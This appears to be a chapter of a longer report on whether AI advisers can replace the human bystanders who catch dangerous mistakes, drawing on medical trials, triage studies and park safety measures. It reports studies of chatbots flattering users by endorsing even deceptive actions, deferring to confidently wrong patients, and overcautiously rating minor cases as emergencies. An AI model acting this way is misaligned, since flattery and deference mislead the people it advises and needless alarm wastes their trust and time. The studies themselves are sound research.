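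## What an AI adviser catches in the bystander's place

An AI adviser can also catch errors. A hiker planning at midnight has no clerk to ask, but a chatbot can tell her that the cable car is closed for maintenance. Most people can spot errors in only a few fields, while a chatbot can comment on a drug dose, a contract or a glacier. Many plans never reached anyone who could judge them, so an adviser that checked every plan could miss a lot of errors and still catch more than bystanders did. This is the strongest argument that AI advice makes people safer overall, and the best evidence for it comes from medicine.

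### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested a tool called AI Consult. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to check the officers' notes during each visit. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

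An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician filled in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moved on. A green tick meant the tool had found no problem. A yellow bell marked a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert popped up on the screen, and the clinician had to acknowledge it but could then keep their original decision.

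The timing of the check affected whether clinicians could use its advice. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. Outside doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, then rated the notes from a sample of visits. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report:

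| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the rates themselves are less certain than the difference between the groups.

The tool helped much less until people at Penda pressed clinicians to heed its warnings. In the first month it reduced treatment errors by about 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed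 at about 40% among those without it.

There was no sign of deskilling. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they were learning to avoid mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that avoided a red response, and nobody tested how they would do without the tool.

In a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri credited the tool with alerting her to a child's condition, which a specialist later confirmed. She said that without the alert, the child "would have just gone home."

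### Fewer errors but similar outcomes

Better notes may not make patients healthier. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that examined patients' health more carefully. It enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics between April and July 2025. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans better when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favoured the tool, with a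 margin of error from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The two studies are consistent if most of the errors were minor. Korom's raters found fault with the treatment in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of the patients in the trial. Most of the errors evidently did no visible harm within two weeks, so preventing some of them could not change outcomes much.

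Clinicians also disregarded some good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

Serious cases were rare in Korom's study, but Korom and colleagues judged that two deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the AI tool's advice. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The clinician did not have the tool, which was running silently for comparison and produced several red alerts that nobody saw. The other patient was an infant with low oxygen. The clinician had the tool, and it recommended giving oxygen, but it is unclear whether the alerts were visible on the screen.

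### Mammograms with fewer human readers

MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial, gives the clearest evidence that AI can take over part of a human check. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers. They also did much less reading, because most images went to one radiologist instead of two.

The reduction in human reading caused no detectable increase in cancers that the screening missed. Sánchez describes the trial's final report, which counted cancers found between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. AI-supported reading also caught a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%) without raising more false alarms.

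The benefit to the women is harder to judge. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the number diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

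The second reading was formal oversight, and it was easy to hand over to the AI system because the system and the radiologist worked from the same image. But a hotel clerk may know things about a hiker's plan that the hiker doesn't type to an AI adviser.

### When people consult a chatbot themselves

Penda's tool read notes written by a trained clinician, who had already decided which symptoms mattered. A member of the public who asks a chatbot has to make that decision alone.

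In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, while others used whatever source they normally would. Given the full descriptions, the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their normal sources.

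The models' knowledge did not carry over into the participants' decisions. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others did not pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first problem the "preformulation gap" and argues that doctors have traditionally closed it by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

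Newer models may be better at getting missing facts out of people, but higher scores on complete descriptions would not show this, because the 2024 models already did very well on those.

### Recognising emergencies

An AI adviser has its best chance to prevent serious harm when somebody describes an emergency without realising it is one. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours to see a doctor in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies.

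That 52% failure rate, which attracted a lot of attention, comes from only four written cases about two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In another 128 responses about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

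The test's unusual instructions made the chatbot choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original instructions, the models under-rated the urgency in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. But in every one of those "failures", the model recommended seeing a doctor, typically the same day, and in many it told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. A doctor who reviewed two of the answers considered them safe. The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often these chatbots endanger people.

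Some newer models still make serious mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (July 2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems. For the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

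An adviser could avoid such misses by sending everyone to hospital, but people would soon stop listening. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) shows a milder form of this overcaution. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 emergencies, but assigned the right level of urgency in only 42–46% of all cases, mostly because they rated less serious cases as too urgent.

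People make many of these mistakes too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as a doctor for 53% of children, GPT-4o for 76% and Grok 3 for 47%. The doctors' choices served as the correct answers, so the study cannot show cases where a nurse or a model was right and the doctor was wrong. Even so, if trained nurses often disagree with doctors, a neighbour who hears about a child's fever is unlikely to be a reliable check.

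### Advisers that do not object

A chatbot can answer only the question it receives, even when it has the information to recognise that the user's plan is dangerous. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and began to hallucinate.

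The doctors never saw his conversation, which they thought was with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer was not simply false. A pharmacist who heard that the man planned to eat it would probably have objected, but he bought it online. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and a current model would probably recognise the danger if a user mentioned food, though the man may not have done so.

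Even a chatbot that has heard the whole plan may flatter the user by approving it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models available at the time endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did when responding to the same accounts, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

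The comparison may overstate how outspoken bystanders are, since people commenting online are probably blunter than a clerk facing a guest. Human advisers in the lottery winnings experiment hardly ever challenged a participant's plan.

Models can also defer to a user who is confidently wrong. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026), six models, most of them from 2024, questioned a simulated patient and then chose a diagnosis from four options. When the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 74% and GPT-3.5's from 64% to 25%. The fall suggests deference, because the patient still gave the facts that pointed to the right answer. In every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's favoured diagnosis, but this is weak evidence on its own, since a random choice among the three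 wrong options would match that diagnosis a third of the time.

Accuracy recovered considerably when a separate model, o1-mini, read the transcript and made the diagnosis. Not having talked to the patient may have helped o1-mini, but it was also better at reasoning than most of the other models, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

A mistaken bystander can also mislead an AI adviser. Ramaswamy and colleagues added a line to some messages saying that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13% of responses with the added line, compared with 3% without it. Nearly all the new recommendations were still medically acceptable.

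Irrelevant facts had a larger effect in one case. When a patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none when the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message. Those results would probably not have reassured a friend who heard about the pills.

### What an adviser does not see

A bystander can notice things that the planner never thinks to mention. The clerk sees that the hiker is wearing tennis shoes. The woman at the Norwegian clinic heard that a caller was not speaking normally, and the bank manager in Ohio saw that her customer was shaken. If the hiker, the caller and the customer had typed their requests into a chatbot, it would have received only a question about a route, a request for a routine appointment and a story about buying a boat.

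Penda's tool had the same limit. In three of the 12 safety reports filed during Korom's study, the tool's advice could not have prevented the problem because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before treatment was complete.

Live data can supply some of the missing information. A chatbot with access to weather forecasts and trail notices can warn of a storm that began after the clerk went home. But it can report snow on a pass only if somebody has published that information, whereas the clerk in the opening example heard about the snow from a guest. The chatbot must also use the information it has. When Kaszuba tested Gemini in the Tatras, it allowed for trail closures but still gave summer walking times for November.

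Cameras and microphones could close other gaps. A phone could recognise unsuitable shoes in a photograph, and a voice assistant might detect that a caller was frightened or slurring their words. But the hiker has to photograph her shoes first, and she probably won't if she thinks they are fine. A system that watched all the time would avoid this problem, but many people would not accept one.

There is some evidence that listening helps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-4o that followed doctors' conversations with simulated patients and suggested diagnoses and further questions. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the system and 62% without it. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same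 wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% if they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it is what automation bias would produce. The study involved only 13 doctors, who could not look anything up when they worked without the system.

An AI adviser can ask questions without new equipment. One question about when the Shasta climbers had left camp would have revealed that they were far behind schedule. In Fraile Navarro's tests, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model did not know, but only 37% asked the patient a direct question. The share asking one ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash, so developers evidently have room to increase it.

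Patients will answer such questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Some spent about three and a half minutes answering a chatbot's questions before they saw a specialist, who received a summary. Specialists rated these summaries far more useful than the usual referral information, which gave only the patient's age and sex. Consultations became 29% shorter. The trial did not count errors, and a shorter consultation may give the specialist less chance to notice something the chatbot did not ask about.

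Questions work best when the planner knows the answer and has no reason to hide it. The hiker can say what shoes she has, but she will say the pass is open because she mistakenly believes it is. Fraudsters coach victims to lie to bank tellers, and they can coach them to lie to a chatbot too.

### Where the gains cover the loss

AI advice breaks even if it prevents enough bad plans to make up for the human catches that disappear. MASAI meets this condition for finding cancers, because it counted them after much of the human reading had been removed. Penda's results are also favourable. If clinicians with the tool consulted their colleagues less, the tool group's error rates already include any errors those colleagues would have caught, and the rates were still lower. Neither study shows that patients lived longer or recovered more often.

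Penda's tool would not have made up for losing a strong human check. It cut treatment errors by 13%, while staff in the Boston hospitals caught 48% of doctors' recorded ordering errors. The two studies defined errors differently, but the gap is wide enough that a hospital should not use results like Penda's to justify removing nurses from the process.

An AI adviser that catches even a few bad plans helps people who would otherwise have asked nobody, as long as it prevents more errors than it introduces.

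Bean's results are less encouraging for people who do have someone to ask. Participants using the 2024 models made no better decisions than people using their normal sources. If using a chatbot also kept participants from mentioning their symptoms to a sensible relative, they were worse off.

Nobody has measured how many of hikers' errors bystanders catch or how many an AI adviser prevents, and the answer may differ between kinds of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 bad plans conflict with published facts, such as a closed cable car, and 30 with conditions that only people on the spot know about, such as fresh snow. Bystanders catch 20% of the first kind and 50% of the second, so 71 bad plans get through. An AI adviser replaces them and prevents 60% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, so 55 get through, which easily meets the condition. But the number of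 bad plans of the second kind that get through rises from 15 to 27, and if fresh snow is much more dangerous than a closed cable car, more hikers will die.

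## Ways to keep people in the path of a plan

An AI adviser that has no report of last night's snow does less harm if the hiker still meets someone who has seen it. Parks, companies and lawmakers can arrange such meetings. They can also make it easier for the people she meets to notice an error, mention it and persuade her. The measures with the most data, at the Grand Canyon and on Mount Fuji, were introduced in response to heat and crowding, but they affect hikers the same way whether the plan came from a chatbot or a guidebook.

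### Rangers on the Grand Canyon's trails

Hikers at the Grand Canyon have an easy walk down in the morning and a harder climb out later, often in great heat. In the National Park Service's *Hike Smart Podcast 01*, a ranger explains that the park started its Preventive Search and Rescue programme in 1997 because the heat was making hundreds of visitors ill every summer and some of them died. The programme's rangers patrol the upper parts of the main trails and talk to people on their way down.

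Gilman's *Helping hikers before they get hurt* gives an example of how a ranger might warn a hiker. The ranger points out that a 12-ounce bottle of water may not last for an 18-mile hike in 110-degree heat, then recommends another trail. The hiker can accept this more easily than a plain "turn back" because she still gets a walk.

The programme mainly restores contact between hikers and people who can spot mistakes in their plans. The hiker does not have to doubt her plan or think of a question, because the ranger speaks first and can see her shoes and water. C.J. Malcolm, who ran the programme in the mid-2010s, said that its staff and volunteers met about 100,000 hikers a year and warned 25,000 to 30,000 of them, for example against hiking to the river in sandals.

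The figures for rescues before and after the programme are rough. *Death Calls to You Again Ranger How Do You Answer* (2022), a garbled blog repost of an article about the programme, gives 482 rescues in 1996 and a trend of about 275 by 2014, a fall of 43%. More reliable sources support both the decline and the later level. Leave No Trace's *Visitor search rescues drain park resources* describes a marked decline after the programme began. Malcolm said calls fell to about 300 a year and stayed there for roughly a decade, and Grand Canyon Conservancy's *Search and Rescue (SAR)* gives about 310 a year.

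The programme probably doesn't deserve credit for the whole fall. The park launched it after the worst year on record, and a better year usually follows an exceptionally bad one anyway. Gilman also notes that the park kept changing how it gathered statistics. Still, heat deaths had dropped by around 2012, and heat injuries seemed to be falling while visitor numbers held fairly steady.

At that time the programme had eight rangers, 60 volunteers and a budget of $210,000 a year. The park had spent $400,000 on helicopter evacuations, searches and rescues the year before. To pay for itself, the programme had to prevent another $210,000 in rescue costs, about a third of the $610,000 the park would then have spent without it. At 100,000 conversations a year, each one cost about $2, not counting the volunteers' time.

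Gilman describes patrols as covering the most popular trails from May to September, so they miss anyone who hikes elsewhere or at other times of year. Some hikers who do meet a patrol listen politely and carry on with their plans. Malcolm's figures count warnings given, and nobody recorded how many plans changed.

### Gates on Mount Fuji

Many climbers used to start up Mount Fuji in the evening and climb through the night without sleeping, to reach the summit for sunrise. This "bullet climbing" leaves people exhausted, cold and at greater risk of altitude sickness. In 2024 Yamanashi Prefecture put a gate on the Yoshida route, the most popular of the four. It closes in the afternoon to anyone without a bed booked in a mountain hut, and admits no more than 4,000 other climbers a day. 三枝 (2026), in *山梨県における富士登山の適正化について*, a presentation by the prefecture's head of Fuji tourism, gives these figures:

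| Season | Gate closed | Fee | Climbers | Climbers at night (7 p.m. to midnight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No gate | Voluntary | 160,449 | 14,469 |
| 2024 | 4 p.m. to 3 a.m. | ¥2,000 | 132,904 | 708 |
| 2025 | 2 p.m. to 3 a.m. | ¥4,000 | 142,814 | 542 |

Night climbing fell by 95% in the first season, while climbing overall fell by only 17%. The closing time probably mattered more than the fee, because overall climbing rose when the prefecture doubled the fee in 2025. That comparison is imperfect, since the other three routes introduced the same fee that year and climbers could no longer save money by switching.

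The prefecture has already decided that one kind of plan is bad, and the gate stops it even if nobody notices an error, however confident the climber is and whatever an app recommended. Because the gate targets only that kind of plan, it stops little else. Travel Voice's *‘Climbing restrictions for Mt.Fuji’ by Yamanashi Prefecture resulted in a 20% decrease* reports that some climbers in 2024 lacked proper shoes and clothes. Others passed the gate just before it closed and climbed to the summit without staying in a hut. The earlier closing time in 2025 made that harder.

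Rescue requests on the Yamanashi side fell by 41% to 27 in the first season, which implies about 46 the year before. There were also fewer climbers, so the rate fell less, from about 2.9 to 2.0 per 10,000. With counts this small, the drop in the rate could be due to chance.

The figures from the Shizuoka side are stronger. Shizuoka restricted entry hours in 2025, and the number of people needing help fell from 64 to 36, according to The Star's *Mount Fuji sees drop in stranded climbers after tougher rules set* (2025). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the weather might have been better, and Shizuoka also introduced a fee and an advance registration system that season.

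Deaths are too rare to show whether the gates work. Six people died on the Shizuoka side in 2024 and none in 2025. The rules had hardly changed by 2026, but six climbers died on the mountain that year, four more than the year before, according to Ziegler (2026), *Diesjährige Klettersaison an Japans beliebtem Fuji endet mit sechs Todesfällen*.

A gate can also send people elsewhere. Kei, in *Why Mount Fuji Is Capped at 4,000 Climbers a Day*, a blog post based on official counts, reports that when only the Yoshida route had a gate, the number of climbers rose by 20% on one of the other routes and 7% on another. Some people climb outside the season. The Asia Business Daily's *19 Out of 79 Rescued Climbers Died* cites an estimate from phone data that 8,000 to 12,000 people a year enter the trails while they are officially closed and most huts are shut.

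### Advisers that send people to a person

Few places have a gate or a patrol, so elsewhere the planner has to contact someone herself. The local news site Buckrail reports that Grand Teton National Park asks visitors to treat AI as a starting point and then check the park's website or talk to a ranger. Many people who plan a trip with a chatbot will never see that request, but the chatbot could pass it on when it gives them a route.

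The wording probably matters. "Check local conditions" is easy to skip, whereas "Phone the ranger station on this number before you leave, and ask whether there is still snow above the lake" gives the hiker someone to call and a question they would not think to ask if they believed the pass was open. An adviser could similarly send someone with a question about drug doses to a pharmacist, and someone who has swallowed a chemical to a poison centre.

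Even if most people ignored the referral, it could replace much of the lost contact. In the earlier invented example, halving contact cut the share of bad plans that three bystanders catch from 33% to 18%. Suppose one planner in five phones a ranger, who sees the error 90% of the time, always mentions it and persuades 70% of callers. The ranger alone catches 12.6% of bad plans, and the ranger and the three bystanders together catch 28%. One call in five is a guess, and a chatbot company could test it by offering the referral to a random half of its users and counting how many tap the number.

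The main drawback of referring users to local people is longer phone queues. A ranger who takes 30 four-minute calls a day spends two hours on the phone, and a popular chatbot could multiply the calls by ten. AI advisers should therefore refer users only when the plan depends on something that a local person probably knows and the adviser can't check. If every answer ends with a referral, users will stop reading the referrals, and the few who do phone will wait behind people with trivial questions.

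Whether a chatbot refers someone to another person also depends on what the user tells it about the plan. If the man who ate sodium bromide asked only what could replace chloride, the chatbot had no obvious reason to send him to a pharmacist.

### Alerts to family and friends

A chatbot can also contact somebody on the user's behalf. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that can notify a parent if a teenager's conversation shows signs of acute distress, after trained staff have reviewed it. This involves another person when the user has told nobody about a plan and would not follow a referral.

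False alarms limit the usefulness of such alerts. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 conversations are dangerous, and a system flags eight of those 10 and 1% of the rest. It sends about 108 alerts, of which eight are justified. A parent or friend who receives many false alarms will soon ignore them. If staff first remove nine-tenths of the false alarms, eight of the remaining 18 alerts are justified, but then strangers have to read private conversations. Some users will hide their plans from a chatbot that might report them, and a few may be in danger from the person it alerts.

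Alerts of this kind suit a crisis better than an ordinary mistake, because a calm question about a mountain pass shows no distress. A button that sends the route and expected return time to a friend would help that hiker more. The friend may notice that the walk is too long for a November day, and can call for help if the hiker does not come back. In offices, a shared AI workspace similarly lets colleagues see each other's AI use, and Chow's participants were more willing to involve colleagues who could see theirs. Sharing fails when the friend knows no more than the hiker, or when so many plans arrive that nobody opens them.

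### A legal right to a human

Some laws guarantee access to a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, the people affected generally have a right to human intervention. Since June 2026, a newer directive has also let customers who buy financial services remotely through online tools such as chatbots ask for a human before they sign.

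These rights help someone who already suspects a problem. A person with a false debt notice knows something is wrong and wants an official to look at the payslips. The bank customer in Ohio who believed she was about to be arrested would not have asked for a second opinion. The branch manager stepped in without being asked, which is what makes a bystander check valuable to someone who is confident but mistaken.

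A right to a human may still protect bystanders indirectly, since a company has to keep some staff to honour it. But the company can meet a narrow duty with a call centre in another city, where nobody can see that a customer is shaking. Neither law gives a hiker who asks a chatbot for advice a right to talk to a person, because the chatbot isn't making a decision about her or selling her a loan.

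### Helping bystanders see the error

Keeping people in the path of a plan is of little use if they can no longer recognise a bad one. One remedy is to schedule practice without AI. Airlines faced a similar problem earlier, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often.

Practice without AI leads to worse results when the machine is better than the person. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, inexperienced doctors' detection rate was about three percentage points higher with AI than after its removal. A clinic that did one examination in ten without AI would therefore find polyps in about 0.3 fewer patients per 100. That loss may be worth accepting to have doctors who can still work when the system fails, but neither of the colonoscopy studies tested whether regular practice preserves skill.

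A hotel clerk's knowledge of current conditions fades fastest, so he needs fresh reports more than exercises. A hotel could keep a book at the desk for returning guests to write what they found on the trails. The book costs almost nothing, but it works only if guests write in it and staff read it. It also contains facts that have not reached the internet, which helps the clerk avoid making the same errors as the chatbot.

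People can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The German trainee doctors who formed a view before consulting a model did this informally. The best support for this practice is Cymek's finding that second inspectors put in less effort when they could see their partner's marks. A clerk can apply the same principle by asking "Which way are you going?" before he looks at the hiker's phone.

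Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer causes delay, and a busy person may write down a hasty guess just to unlock that answer. People who have committed themselves to a view may also reject better advice. Logg's participants, for example, were less inclined to prefer an algorithm's estimate when the alternative was their own. Judging first is therefore most useful where the person has information that the machine lacks.

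### Making it easier to speak

People are more likely to mention an error they see if doing so is clearly their job. In Cymek's monitoring experiments, people stopped slacking when they expected feedback on their own performance. An organisation can therefore name the person who must raise doubts about a plan, and later tell them what came of those doubts. Training can help too, as AARP's BankSafe course apparently did for bank staff.

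However, naming one person may make everyone else feel less responsible. If a hotel appoints a trail adviser, the barman who heard about the snow may assume that the adviser already knows. The hotel would do better to make the adviser responsible for collecting what the others hear.

Staff also need to know what has been checked. In the San Francisco overdose, a note that the dose came from one typed entry and that nobody had confirmed it with the patient's family would have given the nurse a reason to phone. For AI advice, "a chatbot chose this route and nobody has checked it for snow" is a better label than "AI-generated" because onlookers can see from it what to check. The label "AI-generated" could make them either more or less trusting.

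Planners may leave off such a label to protect their reputations. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* cites research in which people saw colleagues who use AI, or admit to it, as lazier, less competent and less trustworthy. In one industry study, employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed AI use, even when the work was equally good. It is safer to mark the unverified parts of every plan, including plans people write themselves, so that the label does not single out AI users.

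People also stop noticing labels they see too often. The San Francisco doctor was used to false alerts, and Beech's receptionists cleared overuse warnings with the return key. If every plan arrives marked "unverified", readers will soon ignore the word.

### Making a warning easier to believe

An AI adviser can prepare the planner to listen to bystanders. When a chatbot gives the hiker a route over the pass, it can add that it found no snow report from this week, and that she should believe a local person who tells her the way is blocked. If the clerk then mentions snow, he is supplying information the chatbot had said was missing, so she doesn't have to choose between his word and the chatbot's.

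No experiment has tested this wording, and a sentence on a screen may have much less effect than a respected colleague. Related results are mixed. A warning about automation bias helped Skitka's participants only a little, and clinicians at Penda Health resolved more alerts only after colleagues coached them.

The instruction should cover warnings only. The Shasta climbers heard opposite advice from two groups at Mushroom Rock, so "trust local people" would not have helped them choose. "If anyone tells you to turn back, stop and check" would at least have favoured the safer advice. But a warning can also be deceptive, as when the fraudster in Ohio claimed to be protecting his victim from something worse. An adviser should therefore tell people to check a warning with a second source if acting on it would mean handing over money or stopping a medicine.

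An AI adviser that lists everything it has not verified will produce a page of disclaimers. A hiker, for example, needs to know which one or two unknowns could wreck her plan, but choosing those requires much of the judgement that the adviser might lack.

### The collapsed bridge in Hickory

All of these measures leave the adviser's error in place for the next user. People who spot the error can sometimes get it corrected for everyone, but a death in North Carolina shows how that can fail.

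On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home in the rain from his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, through a neighbourhood he did not know. His family says that Google Maps directed him over a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier (Schoenbaum, 2023, *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*). His Jeep fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, and he drowned. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs.

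The neighbours had known about the danger since 2013. In its lawsuit, the family claims that several people told Google about it. The suit includes emails from a Hickory resident who used the map's "suggest an edit" feature to report it in September 2020 and reported it again that November. Google replied that it was reviewing the suggestion, but the family claims that the company did nothing more. The family also alleges that the map still showed the road as passable in April 2023, six months after Paxson's death.

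Google Maps showed a continuous road where the bridge had been. The local television station WCNC Charlotte (2023) reviewed a screenshot from MapQuest, a rival service, that correctly showed a gap.

In September 2023, the family sued Google and the companies and businessman it holds responsible for the bridge. Schoenbaum reports that Google spokesperson José Castañeda expressed sympathy, said the company was reviewing the lawsuit, and told the Associated Press, "Our goal is to provide accurate routing information in Maps". McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), a business law newsletter, raises contributory negligence as a possible defence, in which Google would argue that Paxson's own carelessness played a part. The published accounts date from around the filing and give no verdict or settlement, so the claims about Google's conduct remain allegations.

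If the allegations are true, the residents saw the error and reported it to the one company that could correct it for every driver, and the check failed because the company did not act on their warning. A neighbour who flagged down Paxson's car would have saved one person, but a correction in 2020 would have protected everyone who asked for that route over the next two years.

No one had taken responsibility for the road either. The developer's company had dissolved, and the county and the state said they had no authority to repair a private road. Community members put concrete barricades across it only after the accident. They might have done so earlier if they had known nobody else would, though the owners could have objected.

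Companies have a reason not to publish every suggested edit, because some are mistaken or malicious. But while staff investigate a report of danger, a map could show "a user reports that this bridge is out" and offer another route. The warning could save a life, at the risk of delaying drivers by a few minutes if the report is false. The family's lawyers also argue that traffic data should have revealed that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. A company could check such data without waiting for a report.

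Chatbot errors are harder for outsiders to correct than map errors. Anyone in Hickory could open the map and see the missing bridge shown as a road, but the residents of Weldborough in Tasmania could not see what chatbots were telling tourists about hot springs. They would learn of an error only when a tourist arrived looking for the springs. Even if someone reports an error, there may be no single entry to edit, because a chatbot can give a different answer each time. Park staff could check for errors by regularly asking popular chatbots about the park's trails. This is worth doing only if the chatbot companies give staff a way to report errors and tell them what happened to each report.

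### When a favour becomes a job

A serious objection to organising any of this is that it could make the warnings less useful. The clerk warned the hiker as a favour, and it took him ten seconds. If his hotel makes trail advice one of his duties, it may have to train him, pay him for the time and worry about being sued when he is wrong. Its lawyer may then tell him to say only "please consult the rangers", in which case the hiker would hear nothing about the snow.

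In the earlier cases, Elm's post-it notes reduced a receptionist's long search to three words, and somebody asked the fishermen near the Royal Majesty to switch channels before the fishermen had explained what was wrong. Rules that keep a channel clear for serious warnings can block a warning from someone who has not yet managed to explain why it is serious.

Organising these checks need not spoil the conversation. Grand Canyon Conservancy's *Preventive Search and Rescue (PSAR)* describes a prevention team, made up mostly of volunteers, that walks the trails and asks people questions. The park organises when and where the team meets hikers, but the exchange stays friendly and the hiker is free to ignore it. Fuji instead replaced the conversation with a rule, which suits a danger that is common, easy to define and the same for nearly everyone. A mountain pass that can be safe one day and under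 snow the next needs someone who can use discretion.

Employers can often support informal checks without making them a duty. A hotel can keep the desk staffed at breakfast, give the clerk time to chat and put the trail book where guests will see it. It can also promise not to punish him for an honest mistake. These steps help him meet guests and notice mistakes in their plans, but leave him to decide when to speak. Because he may not speak up, an assigned reviewer is still necessary where an error could kill many people, as on a ship or in a hospital.

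### Who should pay

In Yamanashi's view, as 三枝 sets it out, climbers should pay to make the mountain safe because they benefit from its safety. In 2024 fees covered ¥298 million of the ¥430 million that the prefecture spent on the trail, its safety measures and the gate. After the fee doubled, fees covered ¥592 million of a ¥669 million total, which included savings for disaster repairs.

Climbers seem to accept this. In a 2025 survey of more than 9,500 of them, 89% of one language group and 98% of the other supported the restrictions, although most said they would pay no more than the current ¥4,000. The survey took place on the mountain, so it left out anyone the fee had kept at home. Kei quotes one objector who thought it wrong that people without the money could not climb the country's symbolic mountain.

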